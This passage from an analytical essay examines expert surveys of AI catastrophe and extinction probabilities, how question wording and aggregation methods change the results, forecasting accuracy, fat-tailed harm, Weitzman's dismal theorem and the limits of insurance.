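| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment (no end date) | 5% |
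| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |

The rows cover different events, so they don't form a trend. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median was 3% for extinction and 12% for the death of at least 10% of humanity. AI Impacts' main question also includes a permanent loss of human power, even if nobody dies, and it has no deadline.

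Opinion changed less between the two AI Impacts surveys than the doubling of the median, from 5% to 10%, suggests. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In the next survey, 51% did, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

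### Checking the answers against one another

Nobody can check these probabilities against actual catastrophes, but we can compare them with each other. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The superforecasters in 2022 were much less worried about extinction than the experts were, so a person can expect serious AI accidents and still think extinction very unlikely.

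For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2050, the experts' medians were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, a probability P corresponds to an expected number of events of −ln(1 − P). That gives 0.97 events of the smaller kind, and between 0.010 and 0.051 of the larger. Between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of about 800 million, the size rises 16-million-fold, while the expected number falls only 19-fold to 96-fold. If both answers lay on one power law, its tail index would be

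α = ln(19)/ln(16,000,000) ≈ 0.18

under rapid progress, and about 0.28 under slow progress. Both are far below the 0.53 that Clauset found for wars between states. With his index, the 62% would imply a chance of only about 1 in 7,000 that AI kills 10% of humanity by 2050.

This comparison is rough because the 62% was not conditional on either kind of progress and includes events that only destroy property. Excluding those events would make the implied tail even fatter. One explanation for the fat tail is that experts expect a catastrophe to come from something other than a larger version of an ordinary accident. Their written reasons for the smaller event mostly concern cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, whereas a system that escapes human control might do far more harm. People may also overestimate small probabilities.

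Two panels can disagree sharply on similar questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, assuming business as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such harm would be at least 85%. The panel of 2026 put only a quarter of its 62%, or about 16%, before 2031, although its threshold for deaths was far lower. Part of the gap may come from risks such as inequality, where harm can accumulate without any single event. But the two groups can't easily both be right unless nearly all the 18 risks would occur together.

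### Percentages or odds

The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 2%. It asked others to answer in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike. Their median was about 1 in 30 million, some 600,000 times lower.

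People tend to give percentages in whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because anything smaller looks like zero. Answering in odds makes it easier to choose between one in a thousand and one in a million. But the comparison risks may lower the answers, since a person who has just read about lightning will be thinking in millions. We can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the truth. Most of these people had probably never held a numerical belief about extinction and formed one partly in response to the question.

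Experts have thought about the subject more, and some give very small probabilities. The median expert in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow. But the wording of a question affects experts' answers too. AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways in 2023, and its *FAQ* reports that one version produced a median of 10% while the others produced 5%.

The effect was much larger in the next survey, for a question about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

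### A thousand experts can share one mistake

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers who answered in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The range from 1% to 25% covers the middle half of their estimates, but it is not a confidence interval for the true risk.

The confidence interval for the survey's average answer is very narrow. The average of 1,489 answers, combining three wordings of the question, was 18.2%. Answers between 0 and 100% with that average can have a standard deviation of at most √(0.182 × 0.818), or 39 percentage points. The standard error is therefore at most 39/√1,489, or 1 point, and the 95% interval extends at most about 2 points each way. If the sample were random, 18.2% would be a good estimate of the average opinion among such researchers,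 but that is a different quantity from the risk of catastrophe.

The sample was not random either. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about 10%. Nobody knows what the other researchers would have said, but if their average had been 5%, the average for everyone invited would be about 6%, a third of the published figure. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce and measure non-response bias in the earlier survey, but comparing response rates between known groups can't show whether the more worried people in each group were more likely to reply. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

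Selection can greatly affect a survey's average. In one extreme case, organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event began, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

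Averages of expert probabilities leave out people who refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the chance at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group thought too little was known to make an estimate. A median cannot include that last answer, but belief functions, a formal alternative to probabilities, can represent it.

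Even a perfect sample would not make the errors of experts who read the same papers independent. If the errors of any two experts are equally large and have a correlation ρ, the average of n experts is only as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, an invented figure, 1,489 experts are worth 3.3 independent experts. Asking another ten thousand would raise that only to about 3.33, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

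### Combining 0.1% and 25%

A government that wants one number has to combine the answers somehow. The sceptics and the concerned group began at 0.1% and 25%, and the arithmetic mean of these is 12.6%. The other common method is the geometric mean of odds, which Froolow used. With odds of about 0.001 and 0.333, it gives

√(0.001001 × 0.3333) ≈ 0.0183.

Odds of 0.0183 correspond to a probability of 1.8%. So the choice of average changes the result sevenfold, using exactly the same answers.

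The argument for the arithmetic mean is the same as in the example of the pharmacist's two bottles. If one of the two groups is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of a catastrophe is the average of 0.1% and 25%, or about 12.6%.

People who prefer the geometric mean think of experts as observers who each hold part of the evidence. On this view, an expert who says 0.1% claims to have strong evidence against a catastrophe, but the arithmetic mean gives that evidence little weight. If she lowered her answer to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 12.6% to 12.5%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.8% to about 0.06%. This sensitivity to low answers can also be a weakness, because a single careless answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, however many people disagree.

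The geometric mean of odds also has the advantage of giving the same result whether we update the estimates on new evidence before or after combining them. Suppose both groups learn of an event that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by ten, so 0.1% becomes 1.0% and 25% becomes 77%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 15%, as does multiplying the old combined odds by ten. With the arithmetic mean the order matters, since averaging the new probabilities gives 39% but updating the old average of 12.6% gives 59%.

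Defenders of the arithmetic mean have a good answer to this. The concerned group thought the event more likely than the sceptics did, so seeing it happen is also evidence that the concerned group is right. If the analyst raises that group's weight from 50% to 76%, as Bayes' rule requires, the weighted average of the new answers is also 59%.

The geometric mean has often worked well on ordinary forecasting questions, where forecasters hold different information and the answer is soon known. It is less clear that it works for AI risk. After eight weeks of sharing their evidence, the two groups still disagreed by a factor of more than 160, which suggests that they interpreted the same evidence differently. That favours the arithmetic mean, but an analyst must still choose how much weight to give each group. The institute deliberately recruited equal numbers from each side. An analyst who thought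 the sceptics nine times as likely to be right would get an arithmetic mean of 2.6% instead of 12.6%.

### What a good record proves

Giving more weight to better forecasters would solve the problem if anyone could identify them. A forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen. But someone can be perfectly calibrated on questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% and still be very bad at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Their records on questions between 10% and 90% will be identical, even if the second forecaster says 1% when the true probability is one in a million.

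Scoring rules reward forecasters for accurate probabilities. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.001, and one who gave it 1% gets 0.010. If it does happen, the penalties are 6.9 and 4.6. The extra 2.3 points that the 0.1% forecaster then receives cancel the advantage she gains over the 1% forecaster from about 254 questions where the event doesn't happen.

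To tell which of them is right, an analyst needs a large collection of rare-event questions. In 630 independent questions, she should expect several events if the true rate is 1%, and probably none or one if it is 0.1%. If she chooses the higher rate when she sees three or more events and the lower rate otherwise, her chance of being wrong is about 5% or less whichever rate is true. Telling 30% from 50% with the same reliability takes only about 60 questions.

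Narayanan and Kapoor find that far more forecasts would be needed. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who never gives a probability below 1%, each answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scores better under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

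This goes too far, because in their calculation the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each receives hides the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and detecting the difference with the logarithmic rule takes somewhat more than 100,000 questions. Using only questions about rare events reduces the number to hundreds or thousands, depending on how rare the events are. Their practical point still holds, because nobody has hundreds of resolved, independent questions about AI disasters, and skill at forecasting rare floods or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

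They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages inflated answers, because a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. But a forecaster maximizes her expected score under this rule by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, that probability is the mean, about 0.5%. This is about half her higher estimate, and it is the correct probability for a single event.

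### How the forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the forecasters did poorly on those about AI progress. The median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

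Both groups also expected slower progress than occurred on three other measures of AI, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Across all four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

Four questions are weak evidence of anyone's general forecasting skill, particularly when a single surge in AI capabilities determined the answers to all four. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, and no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of extinction risk. Short-term accuracy therefore did not help establish whether the optimists or the pessimists were right about extinction.

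The results weaken one argument for preferring the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who trusted such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters had outperformed subject experts in earlier research. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. Their estimates of extinction may also have depended on progress being slow, since the experts in 2026 thought that rapid progress would make a global catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 about five times as likely.

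### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify these probabilities to a sceptic. An astronomer can defend an estimate of asteroid risk with thousands of observed impacts and well-tested physics, but a forecaster of AI extinction has no suitable reference class, no theory that yields a number and no record on comparable questions. Governments that restrict citizens' freedom owe them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think "an expert said 10%" counts as one.

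They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high number has become a sign of commitment. Politicians interpret the numbers as they like. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, once put the chance of doom at 15% and described herself as an optimist.

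Supporters of forecasting answer that everyone who argues about AI policy relies on probabilities, including those who call the risk "negligible". A number at least lets other people see what the speaker means and whether her views are consistent. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. She has contradicted herself, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. This would have been very hard to notice if she had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely".

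Supporters also value the way that forecasts change as news arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting that it wouldn't happen. This is a real success for forecasting, but it is of limited relevance to extinction. Wars have many precedents, satellites could watch the troops gathering, and the question had an answer within months. (Taleb has a separate objection to such tournaments, which is that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out the size of the harm.)

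Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether a good policy shouldn't also help if the risk turns out to be high. They answer the general charge of one-sidedness by saying that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't lower the risk. Their argument against high estimates applies equally to a confident estimate of nearly zero.

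Even very skilled forecasters' probabilities would depend on what they expect governments and companies to do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some members of the 2026 panel gave low probabilities because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed 10% of humanity. A government that took these low probabilities as a reason to do nothing would make those rules less likely.

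It is more useful to ask experts for the probability of catastrophe with and without a particular policy. The Delphi study came close to this, because its experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks. In that scenario, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm fell from 18 to five. The remaining five included dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts tend to exaggerate every risk, this would affect both scenarios and might largely cancel out when they are compared. But the comparison also depends on how well the experts can predict the effects of safety measures, many of which nobody has tried on a large scale.

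## Why the probability of an event does not measure the expected harm

The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. An event that killed 60 people would count the same in that forecast as one that killed 60 million. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the expected harm, which depends on the size of the event as well as its probability.

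An unlikely loss can outweigh a likely gain if it is large enough. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) retells a story about a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise. The manager is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. But the bet is sensible if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, because the average change is then a fall of 2.3%.

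### From a threshold to the harm beyond it

Let X be the number of deaths in an event and K a threshold, such as a million. An analyst might estimate the expected harm from events above K by multiplying K by the probability of exceeding it. This treats every event above the threshold as if it killed exactly K people. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give the formula with the missing part included. If G is the expected harm from events above K, with smaller events counted as zero, then

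G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

The integral comes from counting the deaths beyond K one at a time. Each one occurs only if the toll reaches that number, so the expected number of deaths beyond K is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each higher toll. For a continuous quantity, that sum becomes the area under the survival function to the right of K.

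With a thin tail, this area is small. In the earlier example of men's heights, those taller than 196 cm have an average height of about 198 cm, so treating them all as 196 cm tall causes an error of only 1%. With a power law whose tail index α is above 1, the integral equals K × P(X > K)/(α − 1), and the formula becomes

G = α/(α − 1) × K × P(X > K).

The expected harm is 1.5 times the simple product when α is 3, 5 times when α is 1.25, and 11 times when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite unless something limits the harm. Taleb proves more generally that, as K rises, the ratio of G to K × P(X > K) approaches 1 for thin tails and α/(α − 1) for fat ones. When α is 1.25, events that kill more than 1,000 people kill 5,000 on average, and those that kill more than 1 million kill 5 million.

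A hazard can be more likely than another to cause a large disaster and still have lower expected harm from large disasters. Suppose that two hazards each kill an average of 5,000 people per event, and that deaths per event follow a pure power law with an α of 3 for the first hazard and 1.25 for the second. About 30% of the first hazard's events kill more than 5,000 people, compared with 13% of the second's. But those large events contribute 2,200 deaths to the first hazard's average of 5,000, and 3,300 to the second's.

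Taleb uses the same gap to question a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate rare risks. Suppose someone gives a 2% probability to an event whose true probability is 1%, and multiplies her 2% by K to get an expected harm of 0.02K. If α is 1.25, the true expected harm is 0.05K, so she has underestimated the harm by 60% even though she doubled the probability. This defence doesn't apply to the members of the public who gave a 2% chance of human extinction, because the death toll of extinction is already part of the question.

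### Adding a ceiling

With a ceiling at the world's population, the expected toll is finite even when α is below 1. Suppose that an AI catastrophe has killed more than a million people, and that its toll follows a power law with an α of 0.5 up to a ceiling of 8 billion. The chance that it reaches the ceiling is (1 million/8 billion)^0.5, or 1.1%. The expected toll is

1 million + ∫ (1 million/x)^0.5 dx ≈ 178 million,

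with the integral running from 1 million to 8 billion. Half of such catastrophes would kill fewer than 4 million people. About 89 million of the 178 million expected deaths, or half, come from the 1.1% chance that everybody dies.

Other tail indices give very different results for the same threshold and ceiling. The second row uses Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for armed conflicts.

| Tail index α | Chance that everyone dies, given more than a million deaths | Expected toll | Share of the expected toll from everyone dying |
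|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 178 million | 50% |
| 0.67 | 0.24% | 57 million | 34% |
| 1 | 0.0125% | 10 million | 10% |
| 1.25 | 0.0013% | 4.6 million | 2% |
| 3 | 2 in a trillion | 1.5 million | almost 0 |

Five forecasters who each held one of these views could agree on a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, but their expected death tolls would range from 15,000 to 1.8 million.

Estimates of the expected harm differ less when the threshold for a catastrophe is higher. For a catastrophe that kills more than a billion people, the expected toll is 4.7 billion if the tail exponent α is 0.5 and 1.5 billion if α is 3, which is a factor of three. For extinction, α makes no difference, because all 8 billion people alive would die and a 1% chance of that always means 80 million expected deaths. People who also count the future generations who would never be born will put the harm much higher,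 but they can still accept the same probability.

We can infer very little about the expected harm from the panel's 62% probability of an event with at least 50 deaths, because the toll could be anywhere from 50 to 8 billion, or zero if the event qualified through property damage alone. Its forecasts for the death of more than 10% of humanity are much more informative, because the toll of such an event can vary by a factor of ten at most.

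### The dispute over forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters earned their name by answering yes-or-no questions. Taleb and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, have had a long and bad-tempered argument about whether that skill helps with extreme risks.

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff varies with the size of the event. They wrote that most real exposures are vanilla and that binaries represent them poorly. They now disagree about whether the paper presented their approaches as complementary. Tetlock thinks it did, and Taleb thinks it argued the opposite.

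A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how wrong a forecaster's estimate can be, but the harm that follows an event may have no practical limit. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record on yes-or-no questions without learning anything about how bad the worst events will be. In their paper on COVID-19 forecasts, Taleb and colleagues accused the superforecasting programme of a "masquerade" and argued that using tournaments instead of extreme value theory to assess tails "violates elementary probability theory".

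In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer that the tournaments were never meant to assess tails. American intelligence agencies sponsored them to improve analysts' judgements about world events, and needed questions that would soon have answers. The organisers chose questions whose outcomes they thought had a probability between 10% and 90%, because a question that everybody gets right doesn't help identify who is skilled. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores, where lower is better, were 25% to 70% below those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

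They describe forecasting as a way to get fewer false alarms for the same number of real warnings. In their illustrative figures, a government that wants to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases if it relies on superforecasters, and in 67% if it relies on ordinary forecasters. The government, not the forecasters, decides how many false alarms are acceptable. If it fears ruin, it can accept many, as Taleb would advise, and still benefit from better forecasts.

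Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. When they wrote, nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the benefit disappeared, or had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams that were good at judging tail risks.

Tetlock and colleagues also think Taleb's side relies on probabilities without saying so. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, and the obvious way to identify those claims is to judge how likely they are to be true. Without such judgements, anyone who could invent a frightening enough story could block a new technology. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

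The 2023 rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, repeats the threshold formula and adds a result about errors in the probability. Under a power law, the toll that events exceed with probability P is proportional to P^(−1/α). If α is 0.5, halving P quadruples the toll. By contrast, halving the probability from 1% to 0.5% raises the cut-off for men's heights only from 191 cm to 193 cm. When P is uncertain and could be very close to zero, the average of the corresponding toll may be infinite. For example, if an analyst starts from a uniform prior and has one event on record, the average is infinite for any α of 0.5 or less.

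This result is correct but less damaging than it looks. It concerns the size of the toll at a given probability, whereas forecasters in a tournament estimate how likely a specified toll is. The infinity also disappears once the toll has an upper limit.

Taleb and colleagues ask for evidence that better probabilities help anyone make decisions. Would it matter in practice, they ask, if a forecaster refined the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%? That is a fair challenge, although the president in Tetlock's example faced a tenfold change. (Each side also questioned the other's success. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be open about the results of his investment strategy, and Taleb and colleagues asked why people who forecast so well aren't rich. Neither point bears on the formula.)

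Some of these claims are mathematical and don't need testing, including the threshold formula and the conclusion that an accurate probability does not determine the expected harm. But the rejoinder's claim that skill at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the harm goes too far. If the shape of the tail stays the same, doubling the probability doubles the expected harm, so an analyst who knows something about the tail will want the most accurate estimate of the probability she can get.

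The other disagreements are empirical, including whether AI harm has a fat tail, whether training improves forecasts of very rare events, and whether officials make better decisions when they have better probability estimates. Tetlock's claim that precaution always depends on a hidden probability is instead about the logic of choice, and some precautionary rules are meant to work without probabilities.

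Forecasters can narrow the gap between probability and expected harm by answering the same question at several thresholds. Reproducing an open-ended exposure exactly would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets, as Taleb notes, but when the harm has a ceiling, a handful gives a useful range. In the example with an α of 0.5, forecasters who were correct would say that a catastrophe with more than a million deaths has a 32% chance of exceeding 10 million, a 10% chance of exceeding 100 million, a 3.2% chance of exceeding a billion and a 1.1% chance of killing everyone. Because the chance of exceeding a given toll can only fall as the toll rises, these answers put the expected toll between about 120 million and 350 million. The true figure is 178 million.

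The smallest probabilities matter most. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance, the chance that everyone dies is about 1 in 9,000. Forecasters would have to estimate that probability well, and Tetlock and colleagues expect training to help least with probabilities of this kind.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected harm is finite when measured in deaths, but it can become infinite when measured in welfare, as economists usually measure it. Martin Weitzman showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and called the result the "dismal theorem".

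Let C be what people consume about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, with today's consumption set to 1. Weitzman uses a standard function for the welfare that people get from consumption,

U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η), which economists call marginal utility. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth. It has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.

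He then assumes that the logarithm of C has a normal distribution and that people must estimate its spread from limited data, starting with a prior that doesn't firmly rule out a very large spread. Their prediction is therefore a fat-tailed Student's t distribution, as in the earlier example with ten observations. Weitzman asks how much consumption people should give up today to provide one guaranteed extra unit in the future. The answer is proportional to the average of C^(−η), which is infinite.

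It is infinite because marginal utility rises faster than the probability falls. The logarithm of C is twice as far below zero when consumption collapses to 0.01% of today's level as when it collapses to 1%. Far out in the tail of a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, doubling the distance lowers the probability by a factor of about 2^9, or 512. But with η at 2, it makes an extra unit of consumption worth 10,000 times more. Doubling the distance again lowers the probability by another factor of about 512 and raises marginal utility by a factor of 100 million. More observations make the tail thinner, so marginal utility starts to rise faster than the probability falls only at a deeper collapse, but no finite number of observations can prevent this.

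Taken literally, this would mean that society should give up nearly all its income for even a slight reduction in the risk. Weitzman doesn't recommend that. His formal theorem includes a minimum level of consumption, D, below which civilisation is dead and things cannot get any worse. He derives D from a number λ (lambda), which represents how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction. When η is 2,

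D = 1/(1 + λ).

For one person's life, λ is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which puts D at about 1% of today's level. For the survival of civilisation, λ might be 1,000 times or far more, which puts D at 0.1% or less. By the theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to choose a value for λ, and nobody knows what it should be.

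### Removing the infinity

The economist William Nordhaus accepts that Weitzman made an important point but argues in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that it holds only under limited conditions, one of which is that marginal utility has no upper limit. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus imagines that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth. With Weitzman's utility function and no minimum level of consumption, society should pay even if the probability of a collision had a million zeros after the decimal point. Nordhaus finds this absurd and thinks losing everything should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

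*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) examines what happens when marginal utility has an upper limit. It compares two distributions of future warming, one with a thin exponential tail and one with a Pareto tail (α = 4/3), that both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. In the paper's simple model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. The table gives the average value of an extra unit of consumption for η = 2 when marginal utility stops rising below a given level of consumption.

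| Level of consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of normal | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 1/11 of normal | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1/100 of normal | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1/1,000 of normal | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

In the first row, the thin tail gives the higher value, which is Pindyck's most surprising conclusion. The thin-tailed distribution has a 36% chance of more than 2°C of warming, compared with 23% for the fat-tailed one. When the worst outcomes are not weighted so much more heavily than bad ones, moderate warming contributes more to the total.

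The lower rows support Weitzman, who had anticipated this objection. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by imposing a limit, but the answer will then depend on that limit, which nobody really understands. Moving the limit from a hundredth of normal consumption to a thousandth makes the fat-tailed result almost five times larger and leaves the thin-tailed result unchanged. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate model. If that function gives unreliable answers for extreme losses, then Nordhaus's reassuring results depend on it too.

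In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) agrees that a fat tail alone does not produce a large expected loss. He explains that the usual climate models assume even 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%. If that happened after two centuries of 2% growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9% a year. With damage that mild, a fatter tail hardly changes the expected loss.

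Nordhaus also asks whether the tail of economic losses is fat enough to give an infinite result. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a low level c is proportional to c^k. Each halving of consumption then makes the outcome 2^k times less likely and an extra unit of consumption 2^η times more valuable, so the average value of an extra unit is finite only if k is greater than η. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail, so the probability of very low consumption falls more slowly than any power of c. This assumption is much stronger than a fat tail in consumption itself, and it gives him an infinite result for every positive η.

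To estimate k, Nordhaus studied falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates, including some from a second dataset, range from about 2.3 to 4.5. He reasons that if k is 3, the average is infinite only if people's risk aversion is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

But Nordhaus seems to have mixed up two kinds of exponent. Adding one to k is right if k describes the density, but his estimates describe the survival function. With those estimates, the average becomes infinite when risk aversion, η, reaches k. A k of 3 therefore requires an η of only 3, and his lowest estimates require about 2.3. Pindyck regards both 2 and 3 as well within the usual range for η. The historical data are therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus claims. They also come from single countries, which could trade with a world that was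 still functioning.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. The worst asteroid impacts may dominate the expected loss, but if nothing can prevent them, they make no difference to the choice between policies. Likewise, a rule that prevents AI-assisted cyberattacks but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged should be judged by the attacks it prevents, even if extinction accounts for half the expected harm. Nordhaus later concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when to use cost–benefit analysis.

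Weitzman used climate change only as an example, and Nordhaus's 2010 list of other possible tail events includes "robotic enslavement". For an AI catastrophe, the equivalent of choosing λ is deciding how bad extinction is. In the earlier example with an α of 0.5, the expected toll was 178 million deaths. If society regards extinction as ten times worse than 8 billion separate deaths, the expected harm rises to the equivalent of 983 million deaths. About 91% of that comes from the 1.1% chance that everyone dies, so the result depends almost entirely on one small probability and one value judgement.

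### What an insurance policy leaves out

Insurers cap their losses by limiting what they pay. Taleb often cites them as people who understand the difference between probability and harm. A health policy that paid the same lump sum to anyone who was "very ill" would be of little use to a patient with an unusually expensive disease, so health insurers tie payments to the cost of treatment.

To price a policy that covers losses between a lower amount a and an upper limit b, an insurer can work out

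expected payment = ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from a to b.

This is part of the area in the threshold formula, so the premium reflects the harm only up to the policy's limit.

Suppose an AI company buys insurance for losses between $10 million and $1 billion. An incident then causes a loss of more than $10 million, and such losses follow a power law with an α of 0.5 up to a ceiling of $1 trillion. The loss has a 90% chance of staying within the policy's limit, but the insurer's expected payment is $180 million, only about 3% of the $6.3 billion expected loss above the first $10 million. The company has to pay whatever the policy doesn't cover, and if it goes bankrupt, the victims or the taxpayer will bear the cost.

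A limit on each policy doesn't protect an insurer from many claims at once. Insurance normally works because one customer's fire or car crash has little to do with another's. If 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, one fault could harm them all on the same day. With a limit of $10 million per policy, the insurers could owe up to $100 billion. They can guard against this by capping their total payout for any one event or by excluding AI losses, but either precaution leaves more of the extreme losses uninsured. A low premium might then mean only that the policy doesn't cover the worst losses.

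## Expressing ignorance and deciding under it

An insurer needs one probability to set a premium, even if its advisers disagree by a factor of 250. Suppose it thinks the risk of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 25% per decade, and considers the two equally likely. (The sceptics and the concerned group started from these two numbers, but for the whole period to 2100.) For a policy that lasts one decade, only the mean of about 12.6% matters, as with the pharmacist's two bottles.

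### What a range adds to a credence

The range starts to matter when people face the same unknown risk repeatedly. If the risk is 12.55% in every decade, the chance of getting through five decades is (1 − 0.1255)^5, or 51%. If the risk is the same in every decade but equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, the chance is the average of 0.999^5 and 0.75^5, or 62%.

| Decades | Chance of surviving them if the risk is 12.6% | Chance if the risk is 0.1% or 25% | Risk in the next decade for survivors of the second case |
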